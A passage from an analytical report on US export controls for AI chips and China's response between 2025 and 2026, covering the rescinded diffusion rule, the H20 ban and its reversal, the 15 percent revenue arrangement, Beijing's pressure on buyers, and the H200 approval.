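On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, promised a strategy of sharing American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries, but he offered no replacement rule. BIS instead issued three guidance documents explaining how it read the existing regulations.

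One piece of BIS guidance concerned Chinese chips. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from buying, using, selling or financing an item they know was made or moved in violation of US export rules. BIS stated that advanced Chinese chips had probably been designed with American software or made with American equipment without the necessary licences, so it would presume that the prohibition applied to them. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) lists the Huawei models covered, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and notes that the guidance extended to people outside the US. A company in Malaysia that installed Ascend chips could therefore face American penalties even if it had never dealt with an American. The guidance allowed buyers to obtain a chip only to test what it could do.

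BIS addressed critics' fear of Chinese competition in two ways. It withdrew the diffusion rule, lifting the caps that might have sent customers to Huawei, and at the same time it made buying from Huawei legally risky. The legal threat had less effect inside China, where American officials had few ways to punish companies that did not depend on the US.

In a second document, on training AI models for Chinese companies, BIS warned that a licence might be necessary if a seller of chips, a data centre or an American employee knew that the work would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid liability by ignoring the signs. Morrison Foerster explained that training a model for a Chinese customer was a warning sign that called for further checks, but a violation also required knowledge of the military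 or weapons use. An ordinary commercial contract to train a chatbot for a Chinese company therefore remained lawful. BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for such work even if they had broken no rule.

The remaining document gave exporters eleven warning signs of smuggling, such as a customer that had bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or one whose delivery address or parent company was unclear. It also recommended visits to data centres and detailed statements of how customers would use the chips. BIS could treat failure to make these checks as an aggravating factor when setting penalties.

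### A rule nobody enforced

The web version of the announcement said that BIS had "announced" a rescission, while the printable version said, more accurately, that it had "initiated" one. An agency generally has to issue a new rule to remove an old one, and BIS had not done so. The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, but sellers ignored it, relying on the department's promise.

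In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and lets Congress overturn them through a fast procedure. The Commerce Department replied that it had only begun the rescission process and that nothing was final. In its legal decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet reviewable. But it found that a blanket refusal to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, and that the department had to send Congress a copy. The law firm Pillsbury later reported that BIS had not sent one.

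On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House budget office a final rule that would have rescinded parts of the framework and set up a simpler one. It withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 still included instructions for exporters applying under a country's TPP allocation.

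Some of the diffusion rule's text was still in the regulations in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased the licensing of H200s for China by amending a paragraph on China that came from the rule.

The control on weights ended in the same uncertain way, since the May 2025 announcement did not mention it separately. In June 2026 the Commerce Department revived the idea in a harsher form, requiring Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The diffusion rule would not have affected those customers, because they used the models online and did not have the weights.

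### The Gulf deals

The withdrawal coincided with President Trump's visit to the Gulf. During the trip, the US and the UAE announced a partnership to build a five-gigawatt AI campus, and press reports put the planned exports at hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia announced a first sale of 18,000 of its newest Blackwell chips to Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns. If each counted as a B300, the chips would total at least 720 million TPP, nearly all that the diffusion rule would have allowed Saudi Arabia through 2027.

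Such projects would still have been possible under the national ceilings. A trusted Emirati company could have reached 320,000 H100s by 2027, and American cloud companies could have added their own chips, but each company would first have had to accept published security conditions. The May deals replaced those conditions with terms that the US negotiated with one government at a time. Steptoe expected other middle-group countries to seek better access in the same way, as part of trade talks.

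The announcements did not authorise any shipments. Exports of advanced chips to Gulf states had required licences since October 2023, and that requirement outlasted the diffusion rule. BIS later relaxed it for selected buyers. By August 2026, the regulations in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* listed approved companies in the UAE that could receive certain advanced chips without a licence.

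The administration soon made exports a policy aim in themselves. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, to secure American dominance through worldwide use of American AI technology and standards. The order used the older argument about influence over rules to support selling more chips.

### What the withdrawal changed for China

The withdrawal changed almost nothing for direct sales to China. The controls of 2022 to 2024 had stayed in place under the diffusion rule and continued after it. Applications to ship H100s or B300s to China still faced a presumption of denial, and Baker McKenzie dates the first exception to January 2026. The H20 was below the thresholds. The diffusion rule's one addition was to require sellers to report memory bandwidth and cluster size for the weaker chips they could ship after notifying BIS.

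The withdrawal changed the rules for countries other than China. A company in Malaysia or Singapore without a Chinese parent could again buy any number of B300s without a licence, and could rent them to Chinese customers. The withdrawal also ended the ban on renting computing power for the largest training runs from data centres in allied countries. BIS instead had its guidance on military and weapons uses, which left most commercial renting lawful.

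It is hard to say how much computing power China gained from the withdrawal, because the rule never operated. Foreign data centres and smuggling routes already existed under Biden, and a company determined to deceive BIS might have evaded the caps too. The withdrawal most likely affected the size of the clusters that Chinese developers could rent abroad. Under the rule, few very large clusters could legally have existed outside the allied group without security checks. After May 2025, the limits were the supply of chips and owners' willingness to rent.

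## The H20 ban, its reversal and the 15% payment, April to August 2025

A month before it dropped the diffusion rule, the Trump administration closed the main remaining legal route for Nvidia's AI chips to reach China. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. On 14 April it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, which Nvidia (2025) disclosed to investors the next day. BIS can impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly, without first publishing a rule.

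The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 rule had not limited memory bandwidth or link speed. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, now needed licences for its MI308, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

The government said it worried that Chinese customers might use H20s in a supercomputer. US rules restrict exports for large Chinese supercomputers even when the chips fall below the usual limits. In Reuters' *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, an outside group argued that the machine DeepSeek used to train its V3 model had probably broken these restrictions. TrendForce relayed a report that Tencent had put H20s in a facility for training a large model. If the report was right, Chinese companies found the H20 useful for some training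 even though it had only 15 percent of an H100's speed.

### What the ban cost Nvidia

Chinese demand for the H20 was rising when the ban came. Nellis, a Reuters journalist, reported that Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance had been ordering more of the chips because DeepSeek's low-cost models had become popular. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the ten weeks before the ban, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter, and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion.

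Nvidia also took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell and parts it had already promised to buy. In April it had forecast a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but the final figure was lower because it reused some of the materials. The charge cut its gross margin for the quarter from about 71 percent to 61 percent.

Nvidia had planned on about $8 billion of H20 orders for the next quarter, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). (Nvidia's fiscal year 2026 began in January 2025.) It sold none to Chinese customers that quarter. Kress had also said that the H20 had no market outside China, but Nvidia then sold about $650 million of the chips to a customer elsewhere, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2025).

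By Nvidia's figures, the ban cost it about $10.5 billion in sales by the end of July. The company could afford this, since its total revenue was still more than 50 percent higher than a year earlier. The larger loss was the future market, which Kress expected to grow to nearly $50 billion. Nvidia could not regain access by weakening the H20 again, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the Hopper design could not be reduced any further and still comply.

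### Rare earths and the July reversal

The ban came during a trade war. China controls most of the world's supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. It had suspended shipments to the US, which threatened American makers of cars, weapons and electronics. Fortune (2025) reported that the two governments reached a trade agreement in Geneva in May, but that American officials soon accused Beijing of still holding back the minerals. On 6 June Trump said that President Xi Jinping had agreed to speed up deliveries, and negotiators then met in London.

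Later that month the White House announced an understanding on how China would expedite the shipments. The official who described it mentioned no American concession in return, and the future of Nvidia's sales was still unclear, according to Wccftech's *US-China Trade Deal “Signed and Sealed,” Says Lutnick*.

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later, after a ban of a little over three months, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured the company it would grant licences. AMD also expected to resume its sales.

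On 15 July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that the chip sales were part of the agreement on rare earth magnets, according to investingLive's *Lutnick* (2025). Other officials defended the sales that day as good for the US in themselves. Both accounts could be true. If selling H20s strengthened the American position, Washington gave nothing up by allowing it. If the sales were a concession, the administration had traded part of a security control for minerals, and Beijing had learned that it could bargain over the rest. Beijing soon discouraged its companies from buying H20s, which is odd if it had negotiated for them. Perhaps it cared more about the precedent of bargaining over export controls, or Lutnick may have overstated the link.

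### The case for selling

Lutnick wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). The stack is the chips and the software that runs on them. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is a large collection of tools and ready-made routines, and programs written for it need extra work to run on Huawei's chips. Chinese companies that keep buying Nvidia's chips therefore keep their engineers writing for CUDA. That leaves fewer people to find faults in Huawei's software and build tools for it, so it improves more slowly.

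Huang had made a similar argument in May. He said half of the world's AI researchers were in China, and that "the platform that wins the AI developers wins AI". He cared particularly about open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, which people use worldwide. If their developers tune them for American chips, customers in other countries have a reason to buy those chips.

The other argument for allowing the sales was commercial. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said that the US should take market share away from Huawei, as Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*. He also expected the sales to hinder Huawei's efforts to win customers in other countries, according to Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Designing a new chip costs about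 the same however many are sold, so a company that loses customers at home has less to spend on its next design. Huang thought that the controls shielded Chinese chipmakers from competition and made them stronger abroad.

Lutnick also said the US should stay one step ahead of what China can build, and that it was not selling its best, second-best or even third-best chips. The research firm Rhodium Group described this as a return to sliding-scale controls, the approach Sullivan had rejected in 2022. But while the earlier scale was tied to the best American chips, Lutnick's was tied to the best Chinese ones, so every improvement at Huawei would become a reason to sell China something better.

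The H20 was ahead of Huawei's Ascend 910C in memory bandwidth and software, but the 910C already had five times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). Whether the H20 was "fourth best" also depends on the measure. It had half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 but 6 percent of its 16-bit speed.

### Would sales have kept China dependent?

Nvidia had a financial interest in this argument, though that does not make it wrong. The argument's weak point is that Chinese companies do not choose their chips freely. Rhodium Group objected that the plan did not fit China's aim of ending its dependence on the US, an aim older than the controls. China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rules. If Beijing will make companies buy Chinese chips as soon as good ones exist, H20 sales delay the switch by a few years at most.

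The April ban had probably weakened the argument too. Customers come to depend on a supplier they trust, and the US government had just cut off Chinese customers without a grace period, leaving orders worth billions of dollars unfilled. Even a company that preferred Nvidia's chips now had good reason to train some of its engineers on Huawei's software.

The claim about Huawei's revenue is easier to test, because it depends on whether Huawei had chips it could not sell. Because of its memory shortage, Huawei could probably sell everything it made in 2025. If so, H20 sales in China that year took little or no revenue from Huawei and added to the country's computing power. Sacks's argument would be stronger for later years, once Huawei could make more chips than its customers wanted, but by then Beijing could also protect Huawei by restricting imports.

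Critics also objected that the H20 was much better than a "deprecated" chip would be, because its fast memory makes it very good at running models. Explaining the demand for Blackwell chips in May, Huang told investors that this kind of work was growing because reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, can need a thousand times as many fragments of text as a simple chatbot reply. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were serving reasoning models too. Developers also train such models partly by having them write many answers and reinforcing the good ones, so a chip that runs models quickly helps with some of the training.

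Defenders of the sales could reply that refusing to sell also has drawbacks. Huang said the restrictions had spurred Chinese innovation, and Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research moved after 2022 towards methods that need less compute. But if Beijing supports its own chipmakers whatever Washington does, a ban speeds them up less than Huang claimed, and sales slow them down less than Sacks hoped. In that case, the main effect of sales is to give China more computing power, which favours the critics for as long as Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand.

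By December 2025 Sacks himself had doubts. After Trump approved the stronger H200, Sacks told Bloomberg, "They're rejecting our chips," and attributed this to China's wish for semiconductor independence (*China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). This fits the critics' prediction about Beijing, but it also means that the sales they feared brought China much less computing power than they might have.

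### Fifteen percent of the revenue

In August the administration announced that it would license Nvidia and AMD to sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds, as Fortune (2025) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

Paying the US Treasury 15 percent of a chip's price did not make the chip less likely to end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which was the risk officials had cited in April. One could defend the charge as a way for the public to share in profits that exist only because the government grants a licence. But it also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales and better chips.

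Officials began reviewing applications in late July, and Nvidia said they granted the first licences in August. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August, Kress said that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. According to Fortune (2025), the company warned in a filing that any request for a share of its revenue "may subject us to litigation" and could help competitors that did not have to pay.

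### Whether the government could charge it

The first legal obstacle was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the modern chip controls. It bars the government from charging fees in connection with licence applications, including for processing or considering them. The government could argue that applying was free and that a company would owe money only after making a sale. But the phrase "in connection with" is broad, and both companies needed a licence before they could make those sales. If officials would not have granted the licences without the promise of payment, the payment seems to have been for the licences.

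The other obstacle was the Constitution, which bars Congress from laying any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from any state. The Supreme Court has read this strictly. In 1998, in *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.*, it unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exports, set as a percentage of the cargo's value, that the government had called a user fee. The Court said that a genuine user fee must fairly match the exporter's use of the services it pays for. A charge of 15 percent of revenue looks much more like the harbour charge than like a fee to cover the cost of reviewing a licence application.

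The government had two possible answers. One was that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay, and a voluntary payment is not a tax. That argument is weak if refusing meant they could sell nothing. The better answer was that TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a chip that goes from there to China without entering the US may not count as an article "exported from any state". This would not help with the ban on licence fees, because Nvidia would still have needed an American licence.

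A court might never have had to decide whether the payment was legal, because Nvidia and AMD, the companies with the clearest right to sue, wanted the licences. A published regulation would have been easier to challenge, since it would have had to name the legal authority for the charge. The administration later used an import tariff for its 25 percent share of H200 sales. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) suggested this may have been a way around the ban on licence fees.

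### What the government collected

By the end of August 2025, the government had not put the 15 percent requirement into a regulation, and Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under the new licences. Kress thought the company could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of them in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased, which would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million. Nvidia could probably have afforded these payments because it had already written off much of its H20 stock.

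The sales never came close to this. Nvidia (2026) put its total H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million, roughly 1 percent of what it had sold in the ten weeks before the ban. A 15 percent payment on that $60 million would be about $9 million. It is unclear whether Nvidia paid even this, or whether AMD paid anything.

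## Beijing's discouragement of H20 purchases and what was bought, July to December 2025

Nvidia sold $60 million of H20s under the August licences, about as much as it had been selling every day before the April ban. Although the US now allowed the sales, officials in Beijing spent the second half of 2025 discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chips.

Chinese authorities discouraged H20 purchases mostly in private. They issued official statements about only two of the six known steps, and neither statement banned chip purchases. Journalists reported the other four, citing unnamed people.

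| Date in 2025 | Step | Chinese body | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Summons over alleged backdoors in the H20 | Cyberspace Administration | Official statement |
| By 12 August | Notices discouraging H20 purchases | Several authorities | Press reports |
| 15 September | Preliminary antitrust finding | State Administration for Market Regulation | Official statement |
| Mid-September | Order to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D | Cyberspace Administration | Press reports |
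| October | Port checks on chip shipments | Customs | Press reports |
| November | Ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres | Central government, agency unclear | Press reports |

### From a summons to a ban

On 31 July, about two weeks after the US lifted its ban on the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, Fortune (2025) reported from the regulator's website. The regulator was worried that someone could use a hidden way into the chips to track them or switch them off remotely. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information and asked for supporting documents, according to the English text in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Such a summons does not usually count as a penalty under Chinese law, so Nvidia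 could go on selling.

The idea of a tracking function came from American politicians who wanted to catch smugglers. In May Senator Tom Cotton had proposed that the Commerce Department require location checks in export-controlled AI chips, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) mentions a similar proposal from Representative Bill Foster. Congress had passed neither. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control, CTV News reported.

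Over the same weeks, Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20. Bloomberg Government reported on 12 August that the advice was strongest for government and national security work by state enterprises or private companies (*China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025). Reuters reported that officials had also asked large internet companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, why they needed H20s when they could buy Chinese chips. A company can still buy the chips after being questioned, but it has to weigh the purchase against its relations with a regulator that supervises most of its business. Informal pressure also leaves no rule for a trading partner to challenge, and officials can drop it without announcing a change of policy.

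On 15 September the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition law, announced that Nvidia had broken China's anti-monopoly law. The case concerned Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, which the regulator had approved in 2020 on several conditions, according to *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025) from the state broadcaster CGTN. The regulator had opened the case late in 2024, before the H20 ban and its reversal, and gave almost no detail of what Nvidia had done wrong.

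Two months later, Nvidia described the Chinese authorities' reasoning in its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly filing to American regulators. It said they considered its sale of degraded chips in China unfair discrimination against Chinese customers, which would break the terms of the Mellanox approval. But US law required Nvidia to sell degraded chips or none, so it could not satisfy both governments. The possible fine was up to 10 percent of its China sales, according to TrendForce's *Beijing Says NVIDIA Violated Anti-Monopoly Law* (2025). That would be $1.7 billion, based on the roughly $17 billion in China sales that Nvidia reported for its fiscal year to January 2025. The Chinese regulator imposed no penalty at the time and said it would continue its investigation.

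The same week, the Financial Times reported the first outright order to stop buying an Nvidia chip. It said the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China, and to cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands. The chip belonged to the Blackwell generation but used ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Its memory bandwidth was about 1,400 gigabytes per second, a third of the H20's, which kept it outside the American licence requirement of April. The newspaper's sources said regulators had concluded that Chinese chips now performed as well as anything Nvidia could legally sell in China.

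In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers at major Chinese ports were inspecting semiconductor shipments. They first checked that companies had stopped ordering the two China-specific chips, then looked for smuggled chips, including some of the same H100s and B200s that BIS was looking for, though for the opposite reason.

On 5 November, Reuters reported the broadest measure, which required new data centres that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on those further along.

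Nvidia's November filing broadly supports these reports. The company wrote that the Chinese government had "restricted customers from purchasing, importing, or using" its data-centre products, including those designed to meet US rules. The filing is better evidence than an unnamed source because executives can be liable for false statements in it. But Nvidia did not specify which agency did what or when, so the details of the September, October and November measures still depend on press accounts.

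### What Nvidia sold

The filings and earnings calls let one follow H20 sales to China through the year.

| Period | H20 revenue from China |
|---|---|
| 27 January to 9 April 2025, before the licence requirement | $4.6 billion |
| Rest of the quarter to 27 July 2025 | None |
| Quarter to 26 October 2025 | About $50 million |
| After 26 October, under the same licences | About $10 million |

The last figure, $10 million, is the difference between the $50 million that Nvidia reported in November and its later total of $60 million. Reuters reported in September that an H20 cost $10,000 to $12,000. At $12,000 each, $60 million buys 5,000 chips, which together have the calculation speed of 750 H100s. At that price, sales in the ten weeks before the ban would have come to about 380,000 chips.

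Nvidia had prepared for much higher sales. In late July, according to DW, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC. These would have brought in about $3.6 billion, near the middle of the $2 billion to $5 billion that Kress thought possible in late August. But by the time she spoke, The Information and Reuters had reported that Nvidia was asking suppliers, including Samsung and the packaging company Amkor, to stop work on the chip. Nvidia said only that it managed its supply chain to suit market conditions. It could still have filled at least some orders with H20s it had written off in the spring but kept.

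On the November call, Nvidia (2025) told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" for the H20, and Kress blamed geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H20, earned about $2 billion that quarter, and the H20 accounted for around a fortieth of that. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the following quarter, and in its February 2026 results it assumed none for the quarter after that.

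Huang told an investor event in New York in October that Nvidia had gone from 95 percent of the Chinese market to zero. That fairly describes new, legal sales of advanced AI chips, but Chinese companies were still using H20s they had bought earlier. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates, from Epoch AI's data, that they had bought almost 1.5 million by April 2025. Nvidia also sold other products in China. According to Fortune, customers with a Chinese billing address bought $2.8 billion of its goods in the quarter to July, when H20 sales there were zero, compared with $3.7 billion a year earlier. Huang was also lobbying Washington to let him sell better chips, and the claim of a zero share supported his case.

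The gap between the sales Kress thought possible and those Nvidia made gives a rough measure of how many chips Chinese companies lost because of Beijing's pressure. Sales within her range would have brought them about 170,000 to 420,000 chips. Those chips would equal 25,000 to 63,000 H100s in calculation speed, less than a quarter of what the Colossus site alone held in late 2025, and 200,000 to 500,000 H100s in memory bandwidth. This estimate assumes that Kress's range was realistic and that customers would have had no other use for the money.

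Nvidia wrote in November that it could not make a competitive data-centre product for China that both governments would approve. In August, the H20 had US approval but effectively lacked China's. Because a US licence only permits a sale, any estimate of what the loosening gave China has to start from the number of chips delivered. The July decision allowed a large transfer of compute, as some critics said, but no transfer on that scale took place in the rest of 2025.

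### Security and supply

Beijing's stated reason was security, and the concern had some basis. Two members of Congress had proposed putting tracking into American chips, and the White House's AI Action Plan, published eight days before the summons, recommended looking into location checks. Nvidia warned investors that tracking or shut-off mechanisms, if Washington required them, "could introduce system vulnerabilities". In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons as normal international practice. The August notices emphasized government and security work, as one would expect from officials who feared a backdoor.

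But the H20 was well over a year older than the proposals, and the regulator offered no technical evidence with its summons. If the H20 could be tracked or shut off, most of the danger came from the roughly 1.5 million that Chinese companies already had, and no report describes a general order to remove them. Pan said that real backdoors would badly damage Nvidia's business worldwide, which is also a reason to doubt that the company had built any. Concern about hidden functions in one chip also does not explain why officials later restricted foreign AI chips in general.

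Worry about depending on US supply fits Beijing's discouragement of H20 purchases better than worry about backdoors. The April ban had shown how suddenly Washington could stop shipments. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, described the Chinese government as wary of American control over its supply of advanced chips and reported that the licensed chips met a cool reception. For a government with this concern, whether the H20 contains a backdoor hardly matters, because the US can cut off support and replacements by changing a regulation.

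### Protecting Chinese chipmakers

Beijing's concern about supply leads it to support Huawei and Huawei's smaller competitors. Nvidia wrote that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from China-based rivals. The reported questions to Tencent and ByteDance, the order on the RTX Pro 6000D and the ban in state-funded data centres also push buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

Nvidia also warned in its filing that Beijing could use chip standards to exclude the H20, though it had not yet done so. A Chinese agency had endorsed standards for data-centre chips based on computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. The H20 does badly on the second measure because its arithmetic is slow and its memory is fast. It has about 0.6 points of TPP per gigabyte per second of bandwidth, compared with 3.8 for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 4.8 for the H100. A minimum between 0.6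 and 3.8 would exclude the H20 but allow the 910C.

Huawei probably did not need the help in 2025, because it could already sell every chip it made. Keeping out H20s therefore deprived Chinese developers of computing power for little immediate gain, which suggests that officials were thinking about later years. Without Nvidia's chips, engineers would have to improve the software for Chinese ones, which Lutnick had hoped to prevent. Chinese chipmakers could also borrow and build with more confidence if they knew their customers could not go back to Nvidia.

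### Anger and bargaining

The Financial Times reported in August that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had offended senior officials in Beijing and helped prompt the guidance against the H20. The timing fits, since he spoke on 15 July and the notices went out over the following weeks. But the antitrust case predated the remark, and the measures kept widening into November, long after an insult would be likely to matter. Officials also had good reason to dislike the plan he described, and the record doesn't show how much each objection contributed. The remark may have sped up the reaction more than it changed its direction.

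The evidence that Beijing was bargaining is mostly a matter of timing. The summons came days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*). The antitrust finding came during another round of talks, and *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says* (Chan, 2025) described the finding as part of rising tension with Washington. *China accuses NVIDIA of violating anti-monopoly laws* (Quoc Duong, 2025) relayed a report that the regulator had reached its conclusion weeks earlier and held it back, which would mean the timing was deliberate.

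It is less clear what Beijing was bargaining for. It may have wanted a better Nvidia chip. Nvidia was developing the B30A, and Huang said in Taipei on 22 August that he was discussing a successor to the H20 with the US government but the decision was Washington's, according to DW's *黄仁勋闪访台积电 称新款芯片出口中国将由华盛顿定夺*. Refusing the H20 showed the Americans that a weak chip would not give them influence in China, and in December Trump approved the stronger H200. But Beijing then obstructed H200 purchases too, which makes little sense if it wanted a better chip.

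High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a more plausible goal. The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese officials wanted the US to relax its controls on HBM as part of a trade deal. Huawei and its competitors would have used the memory in their own chips, so bargaining for it was part of the same policy as protecting the domestic industry. On this reading, Beijing gave up little by turning down H20s, because what it lacked was the memory to make its own chips.

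### Was the H20 simply too weak?

The H20 was a poor chip for training large models, but Chinese buyers knew this when they spent $4.6 billion on it in ten weeks, and its performance did not decline between April and August.

Chinese alternatives to the H20 had improved. ChinaTalk's figures imply that an average AI chip from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head has about 0.15 of an H100's calculation speed, the same as an H20, and that one from Cambricon has about 0.26. Huawei's 910C was already much faster than the H20. Regulators' claim that Chinese chips had caught up with what Nvidia could sell in China was therefore correct for calculation speed, at least on paper. The claim was weaker for memory and software, where the H20 still beat the 910C.

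Demand is more direct evidence, and it suggests that weakness was not the main cause. Reuters reported in early September that Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies still wanted Nvidia's chips despite the official pressure. They wanted reassurance that Nvidia was processing their H20 orders, and they were interested in the B30A even at about twice the H20's price. The evidence on the RTX Pro 6000D is mixed. Reuters found lukewarm interest among some large companies, which thought it expensive for what it did, while the Financial Times described plans for large orders. Beijing's refusal of the H20 therefore overrode the preferences of at least some Chinese companies, whereas the RTX Pro 6000D might have sold only modestly even without official pressure.

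Beijing's wish to end dependence on American chips explains more of its behaviour than the other motives do. It explains Beijing's actions on the H20, the RTX Pro 6000D and state-funded data centres, and its acceptance of a shortage in the meantime. Bargaining probably explains the timing of the two official statements. These explanations are inferred from Beijing's actions, because the only reasons the government published were the alleged backdoors and the Mellanox conditions.

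### What Chinese companies used instead

Some of the replacement chips came from Chinese factories. ChinaTalk estimates that since early 2024 Huawei has sold about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, T-Head 470,000 chips, Baidu's Kunlunxin 200,000, Cambricon 170,000 and Hygon 160,000. Huawei's chips made up more than three-quarters of the Chinese total by calculation speed. Chinese makers had supplied about two-thirds of the AI computing power that companies in China had bought legally since 2020, or about half if smuggled chips are included.

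These shares are quite uncertain. They use manufacturers' advertised speeds, which ChinaTalk doubts Chinese chips always reach, and they don't account for memory. On paper, 650,000 Ascend 910Cs have more than twice the total calculation speed of the 1.5 million H20s that China bought before the ban, but the H20s have almost three times the total memory bandwidth. Huawei's chips were therefore further from replacing H20s for running models than the usual totals of calculation speed imply.

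Companies also turned to smugglers, and had more reason to once the H20 was gone. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China illegally in one quarter of 2025. Nvidia's legal H20 revenue was $50 million in the quarter to October. The most popular smuggled chip was the B200, a Blackwell chip with about 2.5 times the calculation speed of an H100. Other companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, where ByteDance uses a large cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor. Beijing's pressure on H20 orders did not apply to these rentals.

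DeepSeek's experience suggests how companies divided work between Chinese and Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported in August that officials had encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. After repeated technical failures, it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. The H20 was mainly a chip for running models, so Beijing was keeping out an American product for work that Chinese chips could already do. Chinese chips still had problems with training, so developers went on using Nvidia chips they had bought earlier, rented abroad or obtained from smugglers.

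## The approval of H200 sales, December 2025 to May 2026

In the autumn of 2025, while Beijing was still rejecting H20s, the Trump administration considered letting Nvidia sell China a much better chip, the B30A. According to press accounts, Nvidia had designed it for Chinese customers as half of a B300, its best Blackwell chip. It had one processor die instead of two, and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of eight. In August Trump had said he might allow sales of a Blackwell chip with its performance reduced by 30 to 50 percent.

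### The B30A debate

The B30A's reduced performance mattered less than it sounds, because analysts expected Nvidia to charge about half the price of a B300 and developers can connect twice as many of the weaker chips in the clusters they use to train large models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20 percent more than a cluster of B300s with the same peak speed and memory bandwidth, and that Chinese state subsidies could cover the difference.

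The think tank also forecast how sales would divide the AI chips made in 2026. It expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000. If China got no American chips, and buyers in the US took three-quarters of them, the American advantage in new computing power would be

6,890,000 × 0.75 / 167,000 ≈ 31.

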